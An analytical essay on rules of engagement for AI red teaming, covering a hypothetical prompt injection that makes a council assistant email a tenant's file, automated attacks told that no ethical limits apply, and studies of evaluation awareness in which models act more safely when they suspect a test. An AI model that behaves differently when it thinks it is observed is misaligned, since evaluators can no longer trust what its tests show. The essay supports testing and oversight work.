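# Rules of engagement for AI red teaming: what to fix and what to leave to the testers

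## What rules of engagement are, and the dispute about them

Adversarial testing, also called red teaming, is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail, on behalf of the people responsible for it or with their permission. Armies test their own plans this way, security firms test computer networks, and AI developers now test chatbots and other AI systems. Rules of engagement ("the rules" for short) are the written permissions, limits and procedures that testers and the system's owner agree on before a test starts. They typically cover what the testers may attack and when, what they must leave alone, whom they call if something breaks, and what they hand over at the end.

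People disagree about how detailed such rules should be for AI systems. One argument for keeping them brief is that testers look for failures nobody foresaw, which a document written before the test cannot list. But without detailed rules, a tester may attack whatever version is available, keep no notes, and find a real failure that nobody can interpret afterwards.

### Military and security origins

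The terms "red team" and "rules of engagement" both come from the armed forces. The US military spoke of a "red team" as early as the 1960s, when it modelled Soviet behaviour against a "blue team" that stood for the United States (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*). Rules of engagement govern when and how soldiers may use force. *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), a US manual for military lawyers, describes them as commanders' tools for regulating the use of force. *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), a reference text for use by any country, says that such rules authorise force as well as limit it. They cover questions like whether warning shots are allowed, but they do not assign missions or give tactical instructions, such as how to take a hill. Those reach the troops through operations orders.

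Computer security borrowed the phrase, and the usual definition comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency that issues technical guidelines. In *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115), Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) define rules of engagement as detailed guidelines and constraints on how a team carries out a security test. The rules are set before the test starts and give the team "authority to conduct defined activities without the need for additional permissions". The guide is old but still in use. NIST's online glossary entry, *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, repeats the definition word for word, and GSA, the agency that handles much of the US government's purchasing, lists the guide among the references in its *Highly Adaptive Cybersecurity Services (HACS)*.

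The authority that rules of engagement grant matters as much as the constraints they set. An organisation's policies usually forbid anyone to break into its systems. Scarfone and colleagues distinguish rules of engagement from an ordinary test plan because the rules also cover such acts and permit them. A tester who holds this document can follow up a new idea without first finding a manager to approve it, so precise rules can make improvisation easier. The permission covers only what is in the document. Testers who want to depart from the rules need specific permission, normally in writing, from the person who signed them or the person in command.

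The guide includes a template in seven parts, whose structure its authors call illustrative.

| Part of the template | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Introduction | Purpose, scope, assumptions and limitations, risks and ways to reduce them |
| Logistics | Names of testers and contacts, schedule, sites, equipment and tools |
| Communication strategy | Regular contact; what to do in an incident, when to halt and how to resume |
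| Target system or network | What the team may test, and an "exclude list" of what it may not |
| Testing execution | Allowable and unallowable activities, method, handling of data |
| Reporting | What the reports must contain and how often they are due |
| Signature page | Signatures of at least the team leader and senior management |

The template covers method in more detail than the military model does. Under it, the rules list the tools that testers may use on the network, with a suggested write-up of each, and describe the planned activities in significant detail so that all parties know what to expect. This is prudent for a test of a company network, since a careless scan can bring down a server. But critics of detailed rules worry that such detail makes a test predictable.

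### What people call AI red teaming

The 2023 US executive order on AI defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". Feffer and colleagues found this definition strikingly vague, because it leaves open which flaws to look for, who besides the developers should take part, and how to report the results. They surveyed the research literature and examined six exercises on which companies or organisers had published information, including tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference. The exercises differed in their purpose, the system tested and what happened to the findings.

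The teams differed too. Some were hand-picked specialists in fields such as national security, health care or law, with fairly loose limits on time and computing power. Others were crowdworkers or visitors to a live event, who had a fixed amount of time and reached the model only through its ordinary programming interface. In others, a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply) did the attacking, limited by the number of prompts and the cost of computing. Red teaming can mean experts probing for help with weapons, or members of a community looking for answers that offend or mislead people like themselves, and the same rules would hardly suit both.

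Red teaming can be scripted or open-ended. In scripted testing, testers carry out attacks or test cases written in advance. In open-ended testing, they choose what to try as they learn. Organisers can combine the two, for instance by letting people explore first and then turning what they found into test cases that anyone can rerun. Results are often reported as an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that count as successful under a stated scoring rule. If 30 of 200 attempts count, the rate is 15 per cent; under a stricter rule, the same attempts might yield 5 per cent.

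Formal rules seem to be rare in published work on AI. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teaming and reports that none described a pre-engagement stage, in which a security team and its client would agree on rules. Researchers may have agreed on terms and left them out of their papers. Still, people debating detailed rules for AI tests have so far had little documented practice to use as evidence.

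### The objection and the reply

The case against detailed rules is that open-ended testing is valuable because it can turn up failures the organisers did not expect, whereas a detailed document has to set out what they do expect. Testers will tend to do what the document describes, and a clean result then shows only that the system withstood the attacks its owner had already thought of. Real attackers are not bound by such rules, and even Scarfone and colleagues note that testers often have to keep to set time frames while attackers do not. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar worry, that over-specific instructions may confine testers to a narrow band of risks and strategies, though it adds that over-broad ones may give them too little context. Sinha and colleagues, who want AI testers to adopt formal rules, report a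 related complaint that the habits of cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a rapidly changing field. They reject it because attackers take the weakest path through a system, whether that runs through the AI model or through ordinary software. But they also write that rules influence which risks, methods, skills and tools a team favours, and through them the results, which concedes part of the objection.

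The reply examined here comes from The AI Research Center (TAIRC), in its 2026 essay *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*. TAIRC grants that rules can make a test predictable when they dictate every prompt or reward compliance with a narrow script. It proposes fixing six things (the decision, the target, the authority, the safety boundary, the evidence standard and the escalation process) and giving testers broad freedom within them. It argues that the real trade-off is "inspectability versus unrecorded judgment", rather than creativity versus control. Inspectability is how well someone who was not present can establish what the testers did, what they did it to, and why they judged the result as they did. Unrecorded judgment is any choice or assessment by a tester that affected the result but left no trace a reviewer can examine. TAIRC argues that an expert may uncover a genuine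 failure and still leave the institution unable to estimate how much it matters, because nobody can say whether the version tested was the one the institution meant to use or whether its safety controls were on.

The six elements have the following meanings.

- The decision is the choice that the test will inform; its decision owner is the named person or body that will act on the result.
- The target is the exact system under test: model version, instructions, filters, tools, data and user permissions.
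- Authority is permission to carry out named acts on named systems, from someone entitled to give it.
- The safety boundary is the limit that the test's effects must not cross, whether it consists of words, technical barriers or both.
- The evidence standard states what testers must record, and how findings are scored, for a finding to count.
- Escalation means the agreed steps for pausing or stopping a test and telling those who must know.

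TAIRC's text is a newsletter essay offered as governance guidance, not a standard or a study, and it reports no completed evaluation of its own. Its diagnosis rests on published work, chiefly NIST documents and the survey by Feffer and colleagues, who concluded that treating red teaming as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them. Its remedy has less support. The essay cites no comparison between testers who worked under rules of this kind and testers who didn't, so its claim that open-ended discovery and procedural discipline are compatible rests, for now, on argument. The claim about inspectability also needs testing, because keeping a record has drawbacks and some expert judgement may be hard to write down.

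The list of six may also be incomplete. Near its beginning, the same essay gives a longer list, which adds the permitted and prohibited methods, the process for repair, retesting and disclosure, and the threat model. A threat model states which attackers the test is meant to represent, including their aims, skills and access. Some of these additions can fit within the six: a ban on certain methods might belong to authority or to the safety boundary, and a threat model might follow from the decision. They would still affect which attacks testers look for. For example, a threat model that specifies a member of the public with no technical training rules out many attacks before testing begins.

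Other proposals would fix more. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, suggests that specifications for elite red teams at AI laboratories might define the team's depth of expertise, its size, the length of the engagement, its initial access to internal code and the complexity of the malware it may deploy. Most of these are working conditions and prescribe no particular attack, but they determine which attacks are feasible. Two people with a week and no access to the code will not attempt what ten people with access could do in three months. It therefore matters whether anyone can fix the six elements without indirectly fixing much of the method.

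### A council and its housing-benefit assistant

An invented case illustrates these choices. A city council is considering an AI assistant for its housing-benefit office, which helps tenants on low incomes pay their rent. The assistant is a language model that can read the council's case files and send email. The council wants an adversarial test before it decides whether to run a pilot. Case files hold names, addresses and details of income, and nobody can reliably recall a sent email, so a failure during the test could harm a tenant who has never heard of it.

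Suppose the council gives its testers forty questions to put to the assistant, and every answer is acceptable. None of the questions involves a claimant's letter containing a hidden instruction to the assistant, because nobody at the council thought of that. The testers have the skill to try it, but they keep to the list.

Suppose the council instead hires one gifted tester and gives her no rules. Within an afternoon she gets the assistant to email a tenant's file to a stranger. She was working on the supplier's demonstration copy, she cannot remember whether the filter on outgoing mail was switched on, and she kept only a screenshot. The council cannot tell whether the system it would pilot has the same fault. If the file was real, the council must also explain a breach of the tenant's privacy, with no record of who allowed the attempt.

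## What makes a test predictable, and to whom

The objection to detailed rules has three premises: detailed rules narrow what testers try, a narrower test is easier to anticipate, and an anticipated test makes the system look safer than it is. Each can be true, but under different conditions, so treating them as a single claim leads people to blame the rules for problems with other causes.

### The three premises

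Whether detail narrows the testers' search depends on what the rules cover. The council's rules could run to thirty pages on which case files testers may open, which email accounts they may use and whom to ring at night, and still leave every attack open. A list of forty fixed questions gives testers no choice of attack, a case that TAIRC concedes in *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*. It is harder to judge a few examples or a scoring rule, which may steer testers without forbidding anything. Researchers have begun to measure this effect by experiment. Removing the rules doesn't guarantee a wide search either, because a tester with one speciality may spend the whole week on it.

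The second premise holds only for someone who knows how the test is narrow. If the testers use only twelve attacks but keep the list secret, the developer cannot prepare for those twelve in particular. A developer can anticipate even an entirely open-ended test if the same firm comes every year and always opens with the same tricks.

The third premise depends on what people do with their advance knowledge. Suppose the council's supplier learns that testers will hide instructions in claimants' letters. If the supplier makes the assistant ignore such instructions, tenants are safer and a clean result on that attack is accurate. If the supplier only blocks the exact phrases the testers plan to use, a clean result is misleading even for that attack. In both cases the test provides little evidence about attacks nobody tried, and a reader who takes the result as a verdict on the whole system will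 overestimate its safety.

### Predictable to whom

Calling a test "predictable" can mean that the testers' search is easy to anticipate, that the developer knows about the test in advance, or that the tested model responds to signs of a test. These three kinds of predictability have different causes.

| What is predictable | Usual causes | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Testers try only a small range of attacks | Instructions, scoring, shared habits, lack of time | Freedom of method; testers with different backgrounds; a note of what nobody tried |
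| The developer or defender can prepare | Someone shares the plan early, or the testers repeat an old one | Separating planners from defenders; secret or random selection of attacks |
| The model recognises the test | Artificial files, exam-like wording, familiar benchmark questions | Realistic data and tools; a check of the prompts for giveaways |

A test can have any one of these problems without the others. If the council writes a rigid script but keeps it secret from the supplier, the search is narrow but the supplier can't prepare for it. If the council gives testers complete freedom but fills the case files with tenants called Test Person 1 and Test Person 2, the search may be wide, but the model may still recognise the test.

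In ordinary security work, the defender's side usually sees the testers' methods, since senior management signs the rules of engagement under the template by Scarfone and colleagues. The council's supplier has to know some things, such as which version the testers will use and when to expect odd traffic, but it doesn't need the list of attacks. The council could have the supplier sign the pages on the target, the authority, the safety boundary and escalation, and leave the attack plans in an annex that only the testers and the decision owner hold. Some tests of banks' defences already keep the defending staff uninformed. Hiding the methods would not be enough by itself, because a supplier that knows the date could switch on a more cautious configuration for the week. Someone would also have to check that the version under test is the one the council would pilot.

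### When announcing a test beats keeping it secret

It may not always be best for the developer to know as little as possible about a test. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), the economist Edward Lazear argued that whether to announce a school exam's contents depends on how hard it is to learn the material and to monitor the learners. An earlier working-paper version, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), derives the result from a model of drivers and police.

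Take a road of Z miles and G police officers, each of whom can patrol one mile. A driver gains V from speeding on a mile and pays a fine K if caught. If the police choose their positions at random and keep them secret, the chance of being caught on any mile is G/Z, so the expected fine is KG/Z. Every mile looks the same to the driver, who speeds everywhere if the expected fine is less than V and nowhere if it is more. If the police announce their positions, the driver slows down on the G patrolled miles, provided that the fine exceeds the gain, and speeds on the rest. Announcing therefore prevents more speeding when

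KG/Z < V < K.

When there are few police, announcing where they patrol works better than keeping it secret, because secrecy deters nobody and an announcement at least deters speeding on the patrolled miles. Secrecy works better when there are many police, because it deters speeding along the whole road and an announcement would remove most of that deterrence.

In the exam version of the model, there are n items to learn and m questions, V is now the effort of learning an item, and K is the penalty for a question the student can't answer. If the questions are secret, the student learns everything when V is below Km/n and nothing when it is above. If the teacher announces them, the student learns those m items as long as V is below K. Lazear concludes that predictable exams suit people who find the material hard and unpredictable ones suit people who find it easy. This fits the common practice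 of giving young children the ten words for Friday's spelling test in advance, while graduate students may be told only the general subject.

An examiner can also choose something in between by naming a limited set of topics and drawing the questions from it at random. Lazear's example is the California Highway Patrol, which announced before the July 4 weekend of 2004 that it would look for drunk drivers on 250 miles of Interstate 80, without telling drivers where along that stretch it would be. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) showed that irregular bursts of intense surveillance can be part of an optimal policing strategy.

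### The same trade-off in an AI test

This example adapts Lazear's model to AI testing, with invented numbers. Suppose there are 20 classes of attack and the testers have time to try 4. The developer loses 100 for each class the testers break, through lost sales or a delayed launch. It can harden a class in advance at a fixed cost. When the testers try a class, they break it if and only if the developer hasn't hardened it.

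If the testers announce which 4 classes they will test, the developer is sure to lose 100 on each one it doesn't harden, so it hardens all 4 whenever that costs less than 100 per class. It has no reason to spend anything on the other 16.

If the testers draw the 4 at random and keep them secret, each class has a 4 in 20 chance of selection, and the expected loss per class is 20. If hardening costs 10 per class, the developer hardens all 20, spending 200 to avoid an expected loss of 400. If it costs 30 per class, hardening all 20 would cost 600, so the developer hardens none and accepts the expected loss.

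Lazear's intermediate policy does better than either of these when the cost is 30. Suppose the testers publish a list of 13 classes and say that they will draw 4 from it. The expected loss on each listed class is 400/13, or about 30.8, which is just enough to make hardening worthwhile. (With 14 on the list it would drop to 28.6, and the developer would do nothing.)

| Cost of hardening one class | Classes hardened if the 4 are announced | If the 4 are a secret draw from all 20 | If the 4 are a secret draw from a published list of 13 |
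|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 20 | 13 |
| 30 | 4 | 0 | 13 |
| 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these numbers, secrecy backfires when hardening a class costs between 20 and 100. The organisers could also prevent this by testing more classes or increasing the loss for each failure. If hardening a class costs 30, a secret test of 7 classes would raise the expected loss to 35 and persuade the developer to harden everything. A secret test of 4 classes would also persuade the developer if the loss for each failure were above 150.

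The result depends on some strong assumptions. The developer knows all 20 classes, knows that 4 will be tested and that each class is equally likely to be chosen, and cares only about its expected loss. Every class costs the same to harden. If costs differ, a developer facing a secret test hardens every class that costs less than 20, and secrecy still does better than an announcement if there are more than 4 such classes. Hardening one class is also assumed to have no effect on the others, although a filter against one attack may well stop similar ones. Lazear makes the same simplification about learning, but acknowledges that knowing algebra makes calculus easier to learn.

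The example also assumes that the developer has no fear of real attackers. A developer that feared them would have its own reasons to harden the system, much like Lazear's motivated teachers, who would teach some of the material without any exam. Even a very low expected penalty would get these teachers to teach most of it, so Lazear recommends less predictable tests for them. The example differs most from red teaming in assuming that someone can list the classes, because open-ended testers look for failures that nobody has listed.

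A second reason to be careful with the model is that it only compares how well different policies improve people's behavior. Lazear notes that using tests to gather information would need a different, dynamic model, and a council deciding whether to run a pilot mostly wants information. Suppose again that hardening costs 30. After an announced test, the council hears that the testers broke none of the 4 tested classes, although the other 16 of the 20 are unprotected. After a secret test, it hears that they broke all 4, and it rightly concludes that the assistant is weak. Secrecy failed to make the developer prepare, but the result is a much better guide to the system. If the council then insists on repairs to the 4 broken classes, it has as many hardened classes as the announcement would have produced, and good reason to distrust the rest.

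Lazear describes a similar trade-off in tax fraud. When there are few auditors, announcing which items they will check deters more cheating, but keeping quiet raises more revenue because cheats who are caught pay fines. Whether to reveal a red-teaming plan therefore depends on what the organiser wants from the exercise, which is a reason to specify the decision the exercise will inform before settling who may see the plan.

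A small secret test can still mislead by chance. If 5 of the 20 classes were open, a random draw of 4 would miss all 5 about 28 per cent of the time. If 10 were open, it would miss all 10 about 4 per cent of the time.

### A leaked exercise at a nuclear site

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for US nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. Its guards train against mock attackers. Live exercises cost between $50,000 and $85,000 each, so the site simulates most attacks on computers and stages only some live. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) describes what went wrong with one of the live exercises.

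On 26 June 2003 the guards defended the site in four scenarios and won all four, although simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two. The site manager became suspicious. Inspectors found that, the day before, two of the participating guards had been allowed to watch the simulations of all four scenarios. Both denied that this had affected what they did or what they told others. But when the inspectors watched the simulations, they saw that certain early events would reveal which attack was under way. They called the results tainted and advised against relying on them.

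The inspectors also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, several of whom described similar conduct going back to the mid-1980s. They said managers told guards which building and wall the attackers would target, parked trucks where guards could use them as cover, and replaced weaker guards with stronger ones. The inspectors considered this testimony credible but found no documents to support or refute it, and two security contractor employees named by witnesses denied it. The evidence for the 2003 leak is therefore much firmer than the evidence for a long-running practice. The report also doesn't prove that the leak caused the victories. The guards may have been better than the simulations indicated, and the inspectors concluded only that the viewing could have affected the realism of the exercise.

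The test failed because the defenders saw the plan. The planners had specified the four scenarios closely enough to simulate them, but nothing suggests that a vaguer plan would have been more realistic. The case is therefore evidence against the claim that detail itself is the problem. Detail also helped to expose the leak, since the manager had a prediction to compare with the result.

The leak also had a worse effect than an announced AI test would have in the worked example. A developer that hardens four classes still has that protection when real attackers arrive, but knowing which wall the mock attackers will choose doesn't help a guard predict where terrorists would strike.

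The inspectors said one cause was that the contractor that supplied the guards also helped plan the exercises in detail. They recommended that managers reconsider this arrangement and add safeguards against early disclosure. Such safeguards are also rules, about who may see the scenarios and when. The site had trouble again in 2012, during an inspection of the guards that followed a security breach. The inspector general investigated in *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012), and the Associated Press reported in *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test* that questions from a written test had circulated widely among the guards beforehand.

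### How often AI models recognise a test

Unlike a wall or a firewall, an AI model may respond differently when its input looks like a test. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use evaluation awareness. It can distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because it appears to be under observation, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

One way to measure a model's ability to recognize tests is to show it a transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from ordinary use. The usual score is AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. In 2025 Needham and colleagues reported scores of up to 0.83 across nine leading models, and up to 0.95 on tasks where the model uses tools.

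Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *EvalDetectBench* with 12 models and 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They chose the best set of questions for each model, because questions that work well on one can work badly on another. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. The newest of the 12 models is from March 2026, so the study leaves out the strongest current systems, but the trend gives no reason to expect those to do worse.

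These figures show what models can do when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, assuming that the question doesn't distort the answer and that the models answer honestly. They also found that the comparison is sensitive to which model wrote the real-use conversations. This explained 11 per cent of the variation in scores on those conversations, although it should have explained none.

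Another approach is to look for models that raise the possibility of a test themselves, and the rates vary widely. As Li and colleagues recount, Apollo Research found such reasoning in up to a third of some test runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, and Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. *SayDo* (2026), a safety test in which models control simulated robots, found suspicion of a test in 19 per cent of single-reply episodes and 6 per cent of those in which the model acted step by step. Both figures cover only hazardous tasks with visible reasoning, and most of the cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) found no explicit mentions in 35,095 pieces of reasoning from one model and 37 in 44,240 from another.

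If a model doesn't mention that it is being tested, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activity of six openly available models and found in each a signal that separated test questions from real conversations, with a best AUROC above 0.7. Yet when they gave the models 1,000 questions from an honesty benchmark, at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers did contain one.

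That signal may reflect the layout of benchmark questions instead of any recognition of context. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) raises this concern about such measurements, based on evidence from one small model. However, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that a version of that experiment which separated layout from context did find a genuine signal.

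For a safety test, what matters most is whether a model behaves differently when it recognises the test, and the evidence suggests that it may. In the robot study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of episodes where it suspected a test and 39 per cent where it didn't. The other two openly available models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test. This is a correlation, and the episodes that aroused suspicion may have differed in other ways. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct answer but guessed that the test probably called for pouring a liquid, and poured it.

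Other research suggests a causal effect. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) summarises experiments in which researchers altered the internal signal and changed how often models complied with harmful requests. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator has already declined to give a formal assessment of one leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would not be reliable.

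### What gives the test away

A model sees the rules of engagement only if someone includes them in its input. That input consists of messages, files and tool output, so any clue that it is being tested must appear there. Li and colleagues' tasks included a request for a profit-and-loss spreadsheet, with a note that someone would grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both treated the note as decisive evidence of a test. GPT-5.4 classed the task as ordinary business, reasoning that real work is also reviewed.

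*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) examines the reasons six small models gave for judging a prompt to be a test. In the smallest, formatting and artificial-looking inputs accounted for over 90 per cent of the reasons. In the larger ones that share fell to about 60 per cent, and roughly 35 per cent came from recognising a known benchmark or reasoning about the purpose of the request. When 200 prompts that the models had confidently labelled as tests were rewritten, the rewriting alone led the models to relabel an average of 48 per cent as real use. This is fairly direct evidence that a test's wording and content reveal that it is a test, at least to small models. Changing the wording may not be enough to prevent larger models from recognising a test, since they also draw on context and memory.

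None of these studies compared the same test under detailed and brief rules, so the conclusion that models recognise tests because of the test environment is an inference from what models can see. Nor do the studies measure how often a model recognises a skilled person improvising an attack. Li and colleagues counted 20 of Anthropic's human red-team prompts as real use. An improvised attack may look less like a test than a benchmark question does, which would favour open-ended testing, but these figures don't show whether it does.

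Rules can still affect the environment indirectly. If the evidence standard leads testers to announce the scoring inside the task, the model gets an unnecessary clue that it is being tested. The scoring rule can stay in the testers' own document. The safety boundary is harder to reconcile with realism, because the council has good reason to forbid the use of real tenants' files, and invented ones are more likely to look fake. Its testers would need fake tenants with plausible names, untidy letters and a few years of inconsistent rent records, and an email tool that appears to work normally but delivers nothing outside the test.

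## How the wording of instructions changes what testers find

The objection to detailed rules assumes that detail narrows what testers try. If it does, the effect should be easiest to see in the instructions that tell testers what to look for. Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1981 that people may decide differently when the same problem is worded differently, which psychologists call the framing effect. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer and colleagues looked for something similar in red teaming. They reviewed the instructions from past exercises and then ran an experiment with AI models as the attackers.

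### How much instructions vary

The review covers 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 with automated ones. The researchers found that these differ along thirteen dimensions, some concerning the text and others the exercise around it. The last column shows how the later experiment treated each dimension.

| Dimension | Range in past exercises | In the experiment |
|---|---|---|
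| Specificity | Any bad behaviour, to one named risk area | Varied |
| Length | One line, to several hundred words | Measured |
| Examples | None, to complete attack sequences | Measured |
| Definitions of harm | None, to criteria for each category | Measured |
| Testers' expertise | None required, to licensed professionals | Fixed |
| Target and access | A chat window, to programming access to AI agents | Target varied, access fixed |
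| Activity guidelines | Forbidden actions, to orders to ignore ethical limits | Left as in the original text |
| Role | Attacking only, to separate attackers, judges and reporters | Fixed |
| Evaluation | A yes-or-no verdict afterwards, to a score fed back during the attack | Fixed |
| Format of results | Free-form, to a set template | Fixed |
| Resources | Thirty minutes, to two weeks; sometimes a cap on queries | Fixed |
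| Timing | Everyone together, to each tester alone | Fixed |
| Incentives | Fixed pay, prizes or appeals to AI safety | Not applicable |

Instructions for human testers often include conventional rules of engagement. One set, for security professionals, forbids them to delete data but asks them to document that they could have. Instructions for AI attackers tend instead to tell the model that no legal or ethical limits apply, perhaps because it would otherwise refuse. Two exercises that look for the same harm in the same system may share almost none of these properties. The review could cover only published instructions, and some organisers withhold theirs to prevent misuse.

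### An experiment with 45 sets of instructions

For the experiment, Feffer and colleagues used five real sets of instructions written for human testers. In the shortest, at 73 words, the South Korean university KAIST asks people to get prejudiced answers from a chatbot. The longest, at 373 words, comes from a public competition to break AI agents, which the researchers attribute to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The other three came from the AI developers Anthropic and Meta and the security company Gray Swan.

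A language model rewrote each of the five templates to target three domains of harm at three levels of specificity, producing 45 sets of instructions. The domains were harm to autonomy (people's control over their own decisions and work), physical harm and psychological harm. For physical harm, the lowest level named only "physical harm", the middle one named loss of life, and the highest added a request for instructions to make the poison ricin.

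The same attacking model, GLM-4.7-Flash, then wrote 100 attacks from each set of instructions. Its first attempts failed, so the researchers had it refine them with a standard automated procedure. They aimed the attacks at five openly available models, three from the French company Mistral and two from the GLM family, for a total of 22,500 attempts. After they removed attempts where a model failed to respond properly, 20,812 remained. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored every answer from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. Because the attacker and the procedure never changed, only the instructions could make one set of attacks differ systematically from another.

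### Naming a harm broadly or precisely

Broad instructions did best overall, and the middle level did worst.

| Domain | Success rate, broad | Success rate, narrower | Success rate, one specific harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

The partial recovery at the highest level of detail comes entirely from psychological harm. In the other two domains, success rates fell with each increase in detail. Feffer and colleagues give two explanations for the falls. The first is that naming a notorious harm can trigger refusals. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, attacks for physical harm succeeded 13.9 per cent of the time under broad instructions and about 5 per cent at both narrower levels. The second is that detail can confine the search to an area where few attacks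 work. On the oldest Mistral model, the success rate in the autonomy domain fell from 23.8 to 13.8 to 9.7 per cent.

However, a lower success rate doesn't make an instruction worse. Anyone who needs to know whether a model will help make ricin has to ask it about ricin, and a refusal is useful information. Broad instructions let the attacker move towards milder harms that the model is less likely to refuse, and the success rate counts mild and deadly harms equally.

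The levels differ in topic as well as precision. In the autonomy domain, the middle level was about copyright, and the highest asked for a long passage from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*. A model may be better protected against requests for copyrighted text than against attacks on other aspects of autonomy. Because the experiment used only one narrower topic per domain, it can't separate the effect of specificity from the effect of the topic.

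### Length, examples and definitions

The researchers also compared the 45 texts by length and by whether they contained worked examples or definitions of harm. Attacks succeeded 18.0 per cent of the time with short instructions, 14.9 per cent with medium ones and 19.2 per cent with long ones. The success rate was 21.7 per cent with worked examples and 14.4 per cent without them. It was 15.1 per cent with definitions and 18.7 per cent without.

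Feffer and colleagues suggest that short instructions leave the attacker free to use what it already knows and long ones give it material to build on, while medium ones restrict it without helping enough. Long instructions do better than short ones in the raw figures, but worse once the statistical analysis controls for the instructions' other properties. This is probably because the two longest templates are the only two with examples, so the raw average for long instructions includes any effect of the examples.

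A larger weakness is that the researchers chose the harm and its specificity for each text, but length, examples and definitions mostly came with the templates. The UK template has both examples and definitions, while Anthropic's has only examples and Meta's has only definitions. The finding that examples help and definitions hurt therefore depends on the difference between Anthropic's template and Meta's. If each template supplied about the same number of valid attempts, the published averages imply that attacks from Anthropic's template succeeded about 13 percentage points more often than attacks from Meta's.

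Those two templates differ in many other ways. Anthropic's urges testers to be creative and make up their own topics. Meta's tells them to avoid openly offensive wording and limits each message to 30 words. Either set of instructions could explain some of the gap, and the researchers acknowledge that the templates with definitions may have been less effective for other reasons.

### How far the experiment reaches

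Feffer and colleagues repeated the work with a leading commercial model, which they don't name. Success rates rose across the board when that model wrote the attacks and fell when it was the target, but the main patterns held in both cases. The results are therefore not specific to one weak attacker. Because the repetition used the same five templates, it can't show whether examples and definitions caused the differences.

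The effects are also modest. The four properties (specificity, length, examples and definitions) explain about 6 per cent of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded. Adding the template, the domain and the target model raises this to about 10 per cent, and the rest is variation from one attempt to the next. The researchers estimate that a typical change of harm domain multiplies the odds of success by 1.24 and a typical change of target by 1.31. Those changes would raise a success rate of 17 per cent to about 20 and 21 per cent respectively. They conclude that which harm testers look for matters nearly as much as which model they test. But their main targets were all openly available models, and the lower success rates against the commercial model suggest that the choice of model would have mattered more with a more varied set of targets.

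The statistical confidence is probably somewhat overstated. More than 20,000 attempts came from only 45 texts, and attempts from the same text are likely to resemble one another. The analysis accounts for shared templates and domains but not shared texts. A single model also judged every answer, and a different judge might have produced quite different rates.

The attackers were models, which matters more for the dispute about rules because some of the suggested mechanisms may not apply to people. For example, a definition of self-harm might make an AI attacker cautious, but a professional tester would hardly refuse to continue after reading one.

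A success rate also doesn't measure variety. An attacker that finds one fault and exploits it a hundred times scores better than one that finds ten different faults in a hundred attempts. The objection to detailed rules concerns the variety of faults found. Examples might even raise the success rate by narrowing the search, if the attacker imitates them and keeps to what works. Research on creative tasks gives some reason to expect this narrowing. Mohanani and colleagues (2021), whom Feffer and colleagues cite, describe a trade-off between how much information people receive and how diverse their ideas are.

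### Human testers with and without scripts

Evidence about human testers comes from ordinary software testing, where the same argument is much older. Software testers call open-ended testing "exploratory", and their scripts usually give the expected result of each test case.

In *Are Test Cases Needed?*, Itkonen and Mäntylä (2013) describe a 2007 experiment and their own repetition of it. In the original, 79 students tested jEdit, a text editor in which the researchers had planted extra faults. Each student worked for 90 minutes with test cases they had written beforehand and for 90 minutes without any. The students found slightly more defects when working without test cases, though the difference could easily be due to chance. They also submitted about half as many false reports that way, meaning duplicates, reports of faults that didn't exist and reports nobody could understand.

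Many students complained that they had run out of time, so the repetition, with 51 students, had no time limit. The students found slightly more defects with test cases, but again the difference could be due to chance. They also still made more false reports with test cases, and chance is unlikely to explain that difference. Itkonen and Mäntylä suspect that people who follow a script report each departure from the expected result without working out its cause.

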